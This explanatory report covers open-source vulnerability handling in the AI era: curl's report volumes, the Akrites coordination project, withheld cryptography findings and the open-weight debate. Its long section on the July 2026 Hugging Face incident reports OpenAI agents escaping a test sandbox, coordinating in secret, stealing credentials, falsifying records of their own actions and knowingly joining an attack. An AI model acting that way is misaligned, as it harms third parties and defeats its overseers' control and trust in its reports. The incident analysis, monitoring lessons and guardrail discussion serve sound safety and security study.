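Some of the best public figures on security reports come from curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) that it received three or four security reports a week, which a team of seven maintainers assessed. In *Daniel's week* (Stenberg, 2026), he reported that it received about ten a day for several days in October 2026. That week was exceptional, but the rate was roughly twenty times the earlier one.

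Other projects describe the same change. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that messages to the security inbox of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, rose from about nine a month to about 70. In May, Linux founder Linus Torvalds called the project's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers were running the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws.

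The reports have also become more accurate. In January 2026 Stenberg ended curl's bug bounty after a flood of poor AI-written reports. One example in his slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), attributed a crash that never happened to a nonexistent function. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) says such fabrications had practically disappeared by the spring. He says AI played some part in all the hundreds of reports curl received over the following months, and that they were typically correct, though far too long.

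Accurate reports take more work because a maintainer cannot simply dismiss them. Stenberg estimates that each one takes hours to days to assess. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, the repair is usually quick.

### Forty-five findings from one scan

In late October curl joined OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic uses AI to search open-source projects for vulnerabilities. On 5 November an automated email announced 45 of them. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

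| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The completely wrong finding recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

So 91% of the scanner's findings were real problems, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. The difference matters because a vulnerability leads to private discussions, a CVE number and updates by everyone who uses the software, while an ordinary bug can wait. The 11% figure is low partly because curl had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Even so, ordinary bugs had made up only about 43% of curl's vulnerability reports earlier in the year.

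By 18 November the maintainers had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems. The chief executive of Endor Labs, which sells security software, gave a much lower repair rate for open source in general. He said in the Linux Foundation (2026) announcement of Akrites that fewer than 5% of the thousands of validated vulnerabilities found in recent months had a patch. He did not explain how the company counted, but the figure could be roughly right, since few projects have a security team as experienced as curl's and many of the flaws were recent.

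Companies that find vulnerabilities can reduce the burden on maintainers, as Aisle, an AI security company, has done for curl. Its engineers used AI tools on curl for about a year, which led to 35 published vulnerabilities. Its staff also wrote several dozen changes to the code. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) has only praise for the arrangement and credits the skilled people behind the tools. He was less happy with the trivial findings from Anthropic's scanner and said curl might leave the programme if they continued.

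### Money from the companies that make the models

In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenSSF manages the money with Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation fund that pays for security audits and places security experts in open-source projects. This was a large sum for the field, as Alpha-Omega had previously granted a little over $20 million in total.

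The $12.5 million is small for the task. If an experienced engineer costs $250,000 a year, it would pay for 50 engineers for one year, while Alpha-Omega's co-founder spoke of helping hundreds of thousands of projects. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer, said in the same announcement that grants alone would not solve the problem AI tools were causing. He thought OpenSSF could help overworked maintainers sort the reports.

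The donors have good reason to pay, because they depend on open-source software and several of them sell the models that people use to search it for flaws. Akrites also asks companies for engineers, because even with funding, it takes time for someone to learn a particular program well enough to judge whether a strange crash is dangerous.

### From intake to disclosure

Twenty organisations backed Akrites at its launch on 25 June 2026, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, the banks Citi and JPMorganChase, and several security companies. The Rust Foundation, which supports the Rust programming language, was the only non-profit among them. InfoQ's *Linux Foundation Launches Akrites to Protect Critical Open Source Software* distinguishes the project from OpenSSF, which develops standards and tools. Akrites is meant to handle individual flaws through a shared team of security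 engineers.

A company or researcher sends a report to Akrites instead of to the maintainers. *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026) describes the platform as a version of CERT/CC's VINCE. Akrites has added language models that draft patches and look for duplicate reports.

The team then merges reports of the same flaw and confirms that each remaining flaw is real before working on a repair. Francis Perron, who directs the team, explains in *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* (2026) that it will normally have a patch ready before disclosing anything, and will not simply forward scanner output. Perron also wants maintainers involved early in writing the patch, and says that Akrites will use larger projects' existing reporting procedures.

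The last stage is synchronised disclosure. The project releases the corrected version, and everyone who knew about the flaw discloses it at the same time. If one company announced the flaw early, it would expose the others' customers.

### Five reports of one flaw

Wheeler's message *Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* (2026) quotes the Akrites website's example of a popular library that receives "the same vulnerability described five different ways from five reporters in one week".

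Suppose forty companies have built an image library into their products, and two volunteers maintain it in ten spare hours a week between them. On Monday a bank reports that a certain picture crashes the library. On Tuesday a researcher reports that the library miscalculates the width of some pictures. Three more reports follow, each naming a different part of the code. All five have the same cause, but the volunteers can't know that until they have studied them, which takes six hours per report, or three weeks in total. Two of the reporters have attached patches that conflict with each other. Each reporter also has a publication date in mind, so the earliest date becomes the deadline.

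If all five write to Akrites, its engineers can prepare one patch and try all five test pictures on the patched library. If none of the pictures still causes trouble, the reports probably describe the same flaw.

| | Without Akrites | With Akrites |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the volunteers receive | 5 | 1 |
| Hours to assess them | 30 | 6 |
| Proposed patches | 2, in conflict | 1, already tested |
| Publication dates | Up to 5 | 1 |

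Using Akrites is voluntary, however. If two of the five write directly to the volunteers, the volunteers receive three reports and need 18 hours. Merging reports is also risky because two different flaws in the same part of the code can look alike. If the team treats them as one, the other may stay open while everyone believes it is fixed.

Five reports of one flaw is also an extreme case. Christopher Robinson, the chief technology officer of both OpenSSF and Akrites, told Poireault in August that Akrites had already received thousands of reports and that an estimated 30% were duplicates. Judging by the curl scan, validation could save maintainers more time than removing duplicates. Only five of the scan's 45 findings were vulnerabilities, and a team that could identify those five beforehand would have spared the maintainers most of the urgent work. But identifying them takes people who know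 the program, and those people are mostly its maintainers.

### Who pays and who knows

Each Akrites member pays a fee and lends one to ten engineers. The three membership tiers, Associate, General and Premier, have different benefits. Alpha-Omega provides the initial funding.

Akrites members promise to keep unfixed flaws strictly secret. The founders' open letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, calls such a flaw in a widely used package "in effect, a weapon" and says that each additional party that knows about one makes a leak more likely.

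The letter does not specify who will see these flaws. The response team will need to see them, and so will any engineers from member companies who help with the repairs. An engineer on loan from a bank might learn that the bank's systems are open to attack and be unable to tell anyone there. Akrites plans to use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that tell recipients how widely they may share information, but the labels work only if recipients follow them.

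The founders also promise to help operators of critical infrastructure install patches before attackers can exploit the flaws, and to coordinate with governments. If that involves early warnings, a member bank might be protected while a hospital outside the coalition is still exposed. There can be good reasons to warn power grid operators before other businesses. Akrites could publish its rules on who gets a warning, and when, to answer the suspicion that members are buying a head start.

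The phrase "maintainer of last resort" has also led to suspicion that Akrites would publish its own fixed version of any program whose maintainers were too slow, a rumour repeated in a message on the oss-security mailing list. David A. Wheeler, who works for the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, replied that the role applies only when a critical package has no active maintainer. Otherwise, according to the announcement, fixes go back to the original project "on maintainers' terms".

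This is reassuring for a volunteer who disagrees with a proposed patch. Neither the announcement nor the letter defines "active", so it is less clear what happens to a volunteer who is ill for two months. Akrites also promises fixes only for the latest version of an abandoned package, so a hospital running an old version would have to upgrade to benefit.

### The discussion on oss-security

On 4 August 2026 Albert Veli wrote to the same mailing list, a public forum on open-source security, that Akrites seemed to duplicate the "distros list". That list is an older, private one for the makers of Linux distributions, which are operating systems assembled from thousands of open-source packages. Veli feared that the two would become parallel systems and divide the community.

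Alan Coopersmith of Oracle replied that Akrites and the distros list work at different stages. A project writes to the list after it has confirmed and fixed a vulnerability, so that distributions can test the corrected package before the public announcement. The list is therefore involved only in the last of Akrites' stages. Perron agreed and said Akrites wanted to use existing disclosure procedures "without re-inventing anything".

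Coopersmith's answer resolves most of the worry, because the distros list has never removed duplicates or written patches for volunteers. The two groups still overlap at disclosure. If Akrites and the distros list each warn their own members, more people will know about the flaw before the public does, and the two groups will have to agree on a disclosure date. Perron said his team was already looking into how to work with the list.

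### Is a flaw secret if any model can find it?

The Linux journalist Jonathan Corbet objects to the secrecy itself. He argues that a flaw language models can find is not a secret, so treating it as one may only delay the repair. Anil Madhavapeddy (2026), a computer scientist who had recently handled several security problems in open-source software, writes that AI agents can now produce a working attack from just a rumour that a bug exists, which undermines any embargo.

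Duplicate reports are the main evidence that maintainers need a coordinator such as Akrites. They also strengthen the objection, because they suggest that attackers can find flaws without a leak. If five honest people found the image library's flaw within a week, a criminal with the same tools may have found it too. But Robinson estimates that most reports are not duplicates. Secrecy may still delay attackers from finding the flaws in those reports, and a short embargo does little harm if the patch is nearly ready.

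Akrites's founders accept part of the argument. They write that attackers can use AI to work out a flaw from its published patch, so they want to be judged by how many systems have installed a patch rather than how many patches they publish. This measure is demanding, and it is hard to calculate because anyone can copy an open-source library without telling its maintainers.

Since 26 October, the curl project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, and it keeps only high and critical ones private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says more than 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity. He hopes outsiders will help assess the reports and check the fixes. Researchers with AI tools had been examining each new fix for mistakes as soon as curl announced it, and he would like them to do so before the release.

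He admits that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the lesser flaws. The team chose this because its main maintainers were overloaded. They had also considered ignoring low-severity flaws altogether, but the CVE system lets a finder appeal, and somebody else would then have issued the CVE number.

Curl's policy is a sensible compromise for a project with many capable users. It would do less for the image library's two volunteers, the people Akrites could help most, because attackers might be the only ones who read about the flaws they publish.

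### Results since the launch

In August Akrites had a first draft of its tools, and security testers from member companies were about to examine them. Robinson expected the platform to start taking automated reports in September. As of early December Akrites does not appear to have confirmed that it did, or to have published any count of flaws repaired or patches installed. Akrites cannot list its open cases because they are confidential, but it could publish totals, and the patches will be visible in each project's public code.

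The plan to give maintainers a single partner also has competition. Poireault counts five such initiatives announced within about two months, including Akrites and the Open Secure AI Alliance, which says it builds on Akrites. IBM and Red Hat run one called Lightwell, and Chainguard runs another called Athena, although all three companies also belong to Akrites. In July the US government announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house for vulnerabilities in open-source software and critical infrastructure. Unless these bodies share their lists, the image library's volunteers could again receive five reports of the same flaw, this time from five coordinators.

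### A weakness with no maintainer

Akrites repairs libraries by changing their code, but some security problems cannot be fixed this way. In a joint statement published on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that each company's researchers had independently discovered weaknesses in cryptographic methods that help to secure the internet (Anthropic, 2026). No maintainer could fix these weaknesses, because they are in the mathematics behind the methods and affect even a perfectly written program that uses them.

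The researchers were testing what unreleased models could do, which is a common AI safety practice. The results had implications for computer security, and both companies reported them to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. These methods rely on different mathematics, and the companies say the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards issued by NIST.

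The repair therefore exists, but thousands of organisations must each install it in their own systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish their own move in the first half of 2027, having earlier expected it to take several years. In the meantime they have restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods, and strengthened the guardrails that stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These guardrails can slow down people who use the two companies' models, but they don't affect models from other developers.

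The disclosure was confusing. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) reports that neither the companies nor the government named the affected standards or explained how serious the weaknesses were. Some people online speculated that banks and large parts of the internet would be open to attack within weeks. Many also confused these findings with separate research Anthropic had published on 30 November about possible weaknesses in some of the post-quantum methods themselves.

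Withholding the names of the affected standards is easier to defend than withholding the name of a software library would be. The advice to move to post-quantum methods is the same whichever standard is affected, and attackers who knew the name would know where to look. But a company with 200 systems to convert would like to know which to convert first. Outsiders also have to trust the companies' and the government's assurances that there is no immediate threat.

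Shafi Goldwasser, who shared the 2012 Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports holding back a dangerous finding while experts assess it and prepare defences, but she opposes slowing the research. Her article *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) gives two reasons: cryptographic methods earn trust by surviving attacks, and nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The article discloses that she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products.

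The joint statement cites her in support of continued research. Two companies made such discoveries separately, which suggests that others could too and gives reason to expect that secrecy will not last. Corbet's objection also applies here. For a library, the answer is to publish the patch sooner, but these weaknesses may take years to repair. Goldwasser credits the strength of modern cryptography largely to open research and independent review, and outside cryptographers cannot review methods they have not seen. The companies have set a date for protecting their own systems but not for publishing what they found.

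## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026: one event, two kinds of investigation

Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses in cryptography by deliberately testing unreleased models. An earlier test led to an unplanned break-in. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal test of hacking skill left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model hub, to get the answers.

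A security specialist would see this incident as a break-in, with a victim to warn and a way in to close, while a safety researcher would see models acting against their developer's wishes and first want to know why. OpenAI brought in outside experts from both fields, so their investigations can be compared.

### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI had signs of trouble about six weeks before the break-in. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with agents that should have been working alone, as well as cases of forbidden internet access, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 27 June, a monitoring alert led responders to the hacking test, where they also found agents leaving one another messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

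On 5 July, after an internal service failed, security staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. They took it offline, removed the agents' access and built a replacement. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

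Ordinary vulnerability disclosure worked well that same week. On 6 July OpenAI reported a flaw in the service's software to its maker, JFrog, so JFrog knew within a day. But the leaders of the response still hadn't heard what their own colleagues had seen in May. OpenAI has since admitted weaknesses in how it escalated early signs of misbehaviour by its models.

Hugging Face also missed signals. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, its systems raised alerts during the attack, but nobody gave them enough priority or connected them in time. The agents moved through its network over a weekend, and Hugging Face cut them off on Monday 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack that AI agents had carried out from start to finish. The company said that it did not know which model powered the agents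 and that it had informed law enforcement.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe. On 19 July another alert went off at OpenAI, and staff began shutting down the tests. A day later they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence. OpenAI learned from that conversation that both companies were investigating the same event (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI told the public about the incident on 21 July.

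In that first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. According to the later technical report, however, the alert of 19 July concerned agents' activity in OpenAI's own network and came six days after Hugging Face had ended the attack on its systems. OpenAI needed Hugging Face's evidence to connect the two. If the companies had compared technical evidence on 17 July, they might have made the connection sooner. The Open Secure AI Alliance, which wants to make such sharing easier, cited the case at its launch.

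The rest of the information came out in stages. AI executives pressed OpenAI for details, and on 24 July it promised a technical report, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 27 July, and OpenAI added seven bullet points the next day. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) describes how each company supplied facts that the other had left out. OpenAI, for instance, named the software through which its models had escaped.

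On 10 August The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's staff had gone weeks without noticing the agents' secret message board. OpenAI's full report of 26 August corrected this in a way that made the company look worse. Some staff had noticed the board in May, but the news had not reached the people who needed it.

### Guardrails that blocked the investigators

Hugging Face had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions to find out what the intruder had done. This would normally have taken days, so it used language models to speed up the work. It first tried commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and sent them large amounts of the attacker's real commands and programs. The providers' guardrails blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker or, as noze explains, analyzing an attack from launching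 one.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis then took hours. Running the model locally also kept the attack data, including the stolen credentials, inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and vet such a model before they need it. It says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and it sent its feedback to the providers.

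That caveat is sensible, because if claiming to investigate an attack were enough to get past a guardrail, attackers would claim it too. A provider can instead check in advance who is asking. OpenAI does this through a program called Trusted Access for Cyber, to which it admitted Hugging Face after the attack. But a hospital that discovers a break-in on a Saturday night cannot wait for a provider to process its application, and it may have neither the hardware nor the staff to run a large model itself.

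Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so its advice also suits its interests. But safety researchers ran into the same obstacle. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that OpenAI's guardrails against cyber misuse at first hampered their study of the incident. OpenAI gave them a version of its model without those guardrails, and they call that version "crucial" for their work. They were working in OpenAI's offices at its invitation, while Hugging Face was an outsider responding to an emergency.

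### CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI engaged the security company CrowdStrike to help examine the intrusion. Two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, studied the models' behaviour. METR is a non-profit that tests whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks.

| | CrowdStrike | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The models' actions in both companies' networks, and the effects on others | Seven agreed questions about the models' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration |
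| Access | Not disclosed | About 1,300 records of agents' work, 1.2 million message-board entries and interviews with nine researchers |
| Time | From the early days of the response; total not disclosed | Six days on site, over three visits |
| Payment | Not disclosed | No fee, but about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models |
| Main limits | No published report of its own | No use of the main model involved; OpenAI could remove non-public information |

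OpenAI says it retained CrowdStrike "to assist counsel", so CrowdStrike worked with OpenAI's lawyers. American companies often hire investigators this way because it can help them keep the findings confidential in a lawsuit, though OpenAI gives no reason for its choice. Confidentiality is normal in security work, where the client usually decides what to publish, but it means outsiders have only OpenAI's word that CrowdStrike validated "key findings". They cannot tell which findings those were, or whether CrowdStrike disagreed with any others.

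Wijk and colleagues published their terms and a long account of their difficulties. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, originally had two days. They began with about 80 transcripts selected by OpenAI, each recording what one agent did and wrote. During the visit they received about 200 more, and late on the last day a full copy of the message board. Their first draft warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

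OpenAI invited the investigators back twice. In August it confirmed that the transcripts they had seen by then covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit it gave them a much larger set, selected with a simple search similar to one they had proposed. They estimated that they now had a little over 90% of the relevant activity.

The investigators learned only from the larger set that agents had falsified some records of their own actions. They found this in about 7% of the transcripts, always on a small scale. Their report would have missed it if they had stopped after two visits. OpenAI deserves credit for granting the extra access, but it could have refused.

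The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Hugging Face avoided this conflict of interest by using GLM-5.2, though this was partly luck, because it chose GLM-5.2 before it knew which model had attacked it.

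OpenAI also controlled what the investigators could publish, except for the general scope and terms of their work. Their private report contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI let them publish 30, so they paraphrased some of the others. They say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers can take these limits into account, which they cannot do with CrowdStrike's unpublished work.

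### Lessons for security and for alignment

OpenAI's technical report has one chapter of lessons for security and another for alignment. In the security chapter, OpenAI warns that organisations can no longer assume a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction. It recommends setting up several independent barriers, so that one failure does not let an attacker through, and continually testing them with AI. In the alignment chapter, it examines why its models behaved as they did. They had sometimes earned rewards for cheating during training, they rarely gave up on a task, and they took on goals from one another.

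The response of 5 July shows what a security team can miss when it works without this second kind of knowledge. The team closed the known route, removed the exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, but agents found another way out within days. OpenAI later worked out why they kept trying. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents were probably stuck on impossible tasks and looking for ways round them. Strict enough isolation might have contained them whatever their reasons, but anyone who understood those reasons would have had good grounds to stop the test.

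An alignment team working alone would have missed at least as much. Wijk and colleagues relied on the two companies' timelines for technical details of the attack, and the extent of the damage was outside their scope. Transcripts could help explain why an agent had used a stolen credential, but Hugging Face first needed to know which credentials to cancel. Matching credentials, which is routine security work, also revealed the connection between the two companies' incidents.

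Reading the agents' reasoning corrected an early misunderstanding. Hugging Face's logs showed that whenever an agent issued a destructive command to its cloud systems, it requested only a simulation. From the logs alone, this looked like caution, and in July Forlini suggested that the models might not have regarded their work as cheating. A month later, Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had identified the attack in their reasoning as unethical and outside their task, but had joined in anyway to help the group.

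OpenAI had first said that the agents wanted the test's solutions. From the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the automatic marker worked. The agents already had a way to produce the required answers, but they assumed in their reasoning that the marker would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

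A model's motive affects the remedy. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, a simple filter that holds destructive actions until a person approves them should be enough. If it was deliberately evading control, it would get around the filter, and its developer would need stronger and more expensive measures. A log of the deletion may not be enough to show whether the model was confused or evasive.

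The two fields can still judge the same remedy differently. After the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. A safety team that measures rates would consider that an excellent result. A security team might still worry, because about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and a hundredfold reduction would leave seven. That estimate is rough because the agents influenced one another, but a single agent that finds a way out and tells the rest may be enough to start an attack.

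OpenAI's most promising change combines the two kinds of work. Programs that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour now send alerts to both researchers and security engineers. OpenAI had such programs before the incident, but they were not running on this test. It estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, though this may be optimistic because OpenAI improved its monitoring after studying the incident. In June, the staff on call let the test continue. For the most serious alerts, responders are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

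Heidy Khlaaf, who criticised the use of security scores for safety harms, thinks discussing the models' motives is a distraction. She worked at OpenAI until 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research non-profit. In an interview described by the institute, she blamed OpenAI for "sidelining very basic engineering practices" and said that talk of autonomous models helped it escape responsibility. The missed warnings and absent monitors support much of her criticism. Her claim that basic practices could have "perfectly prevented" the incident is harder to establish, because the agents used flaws nobody had known about. Studying how a model reasons also does not excuse its developer. For example, the evidence about impossible tasks points to a fault in the test OpenAI chose to run.

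### Investigation by invitation

In late July, before its staff went to OpenAI's offices, METR called on AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to investigate the worst ones in depth. It wanted independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them closely. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 cases of agents from major developers acting against their users' intentions.

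METR wanted investigators to establish what happened and then trace the behaviour to its causes in training. They would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally, they would also remove parts of that data and observe how the models' behaviour changed. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

At OpenAI, the investigators eventually got most of the transcripts and spoke to staff. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI had also closed to its own researchers, and their scope did not include how training led to the models' behavior. OpenAI gives its own explanation of that in the alignment chapter of its report. Wijk and colleagues did not see the report before publication and had no mandate to check it, so no outside researcher has publicly confirmed the explanation.

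They were also not allowed to examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, and this restriction soon looked important. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Finds Evidence It Failed to Monitor Other A.I. Agents* quotes a Reuters report that OpenAI had discovered other escapes during its investigation. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. The EU's AI Act gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a serious incident, and two days to report the most severe. Two members of the US Congress had earlier asked OpenAI whether it knew of cases similar to the Hugging Face attack, and one of them said that the company had refused to answer.

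Critics object that outsiders could investigate only with OpenAI's consent. Two experts, Arnold and Llerena, point out that no US government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to examine the technical facts and OpenAI's conduct. Common Dreams reports that they want a federal body that can compel companies to provide documents and testimony and can work with groups such as METR. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it withheld details from the published findings. Khlaaf, quoted by the AI Now Institute, replies that outside experts already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have intellectual property to protect.

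Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. These concerns, which come with voluntary access, influenced some of their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. They published within four weeks of agreeing on the terms, a speed that a new agency may struggle to match. A federal investigator would not have to worry about being invited back, but it would need staff who can trace stolen credentials as well as staff who can interpret a model's reasoning, and it would have to get them into the company before the evidence disappeared.

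## The Open Secure AI Alliance and its proposal for sharing incidents

On 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, NVIDIA and 36 partners launched the Open Secure AI Alliance. Its members share open tools for protecting AI agents and argue against blanket restrictions on open-weight models. A week later, some members proposed a system for companies to report their agents' accidents and near misses confidentially, so that others could learn from them.

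### Members and tools

The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) lists the alliance's first 37 partners, including Microsoft, IBM, CrowdStrike and the delivery company DoorDash. By 4 August the alliance had more than 120 members, including BlackRock, Intel and Visa, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

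Most members sell software, computing or security. The later list of partners in NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* includes EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, but not METR or Redwood Research, the two safety organisations that investigated OpenAI's agents.

The alliance mainly collects code, whereas CoSAI mainly writes guidance. An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, the surrounding program that gives the model information, carries out its requests and limits what it can do. Many of the contributed tools work on the harness. The table lists some of the contributed tools, drawn from the launch announcement and NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*.

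| Tool | Contributor | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| OpenShell | NVIDIA | Restricts what an agent can see and do |
| Cedar | Amazon | Lets developers write exact rules on what an agent may do |
| SPIFFE/SPIRE | HPE, with others | Lets agents and services prove their identity |
| PyRIT | Microsoft | Automates red teaming |
| RAMPART | Microsoft | Turns incidents and red-team findings into repeatable tests |
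| ADR | Uber | Reconstructs an agent's actions, from prompt to outcome |

The furniture shop's developer could use Cedar to write the rule that limits which orders the assistant may open. Such a rule works whether the model is open or closed.

Uber says its tool monitors more than 200,000 agent sessions a day, so at least one of the contributions is in heavy use. But PyRIT and several others existed before the alliance, so their popularity is weak evidence of what the alliance has added.

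### A model that defenders can run themselves

NVIDIA argues that defenders need AI models they can inspect, adapt and run on their own machines. Its main example is Hugging Face, which had to analyse the attack with an open-weight model after commercial models' guardrails blocked its requests. The Linux Foundation adds that attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need equally capable models to detect and simulate what attackers do. It also warns that if everyone depends on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure.

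The case for running a model locally is strong, since no supplier can then refuse a request or go offline during an emergency. Adapting a model is also reasonable. For example, CrowdStrike is training a small NVIDIA model to write the database queries its analysts use in investigations, and reports 96% accuracy, though only in its own tests.

The claim about inspection is weaker. The Linux Foundation says open-source software earned its place by being "observable", and wants the same for AI. A programmer can read the source code of an image library and find the line that causes a crash. Nobody can read billions of weights that way, which is why a backdoor can go undetected in a model that anyone can download. Outsiders can still test an open-weight model as often as they like and study its internal workings, which is valuable for safety research. The comparison with open-source software fits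 the harness much better, because a harness is ordinary code.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the main opposing argument in a statement Anthropic published the same week. He worries that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He writes that open-weight models may carry a higher risk because it is very difficult to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and a developer cannot withdraw the weights after releasing them.

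Suppose someone finds a jailbreak that makes a model write working attack programs. If the model is closed, its provider can change the filters for every user the same day. If its weights are public, the maker can release a safer version, but an attacker can keep the old one and train it further until it no longer refuses anything. Gene Moody of the security company Action1 similarly argues in Muncaster (2026), *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, that once a model runs in isolation, its safety controls are just more software that the user can remove.

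Amodei also disputes the assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. A capable model might let someone quickly make a pandemic virus from common materials, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute.

The Linux Foundation concedes that developers can't control weights once they are released, and that modified versions can be hard to trace. NVIDIA argues that closed models can be misused too, and that keeping weights closed won't stop determined attackers from seeking powerful AI. It wants developers to combine openness with safeguards, rules against misuse, rigorous evaluation and fast repairs.

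This is a good reply for models that are already public. Attackers can download GLM-5.2 too, so keeping it from Hugging Face would have protected nobody. The reply is less convincing for a future model that is better at attacking than any now available, because releasing it would give attackers a new capability that no one could take back. It is also less convincing for biology than for software, because defenders can use the same model to find and repair software flaws but have no comparable way to patch the human body. Even in software, repairs are falling behind, which is why Akrites exists.

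The two sides are closer on policy than they appear. Amodei says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that banning American businesses from using them would not stop criminals. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and would use the results to judge whether open ones are more dangerous. The alliance also wants rigorous evaluation. The remaining dispute is whether a developer should have to withhold a model that does badly. NVIDIA opposes "blanket restrictions" in its launch statement but does not explain what should happen to such a model.

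### Who profits from openness

Both sides have money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that NVIDIA benefits from any model that increases demand for its chips, whoever makes the model. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models, and both were preparing to go public. Cheap open models could reduce their profits.

The launch also came during a lobbying campaign. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Critics, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, said the resulting scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competition.

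Two days later, 25 companies published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), asking the US government to avoid premature restrictions. The letter appeared four days after reports that the administration was reviving a plan to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. None of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Google and OpenAI signed within days, but Anthropic did not, as Willison noted.

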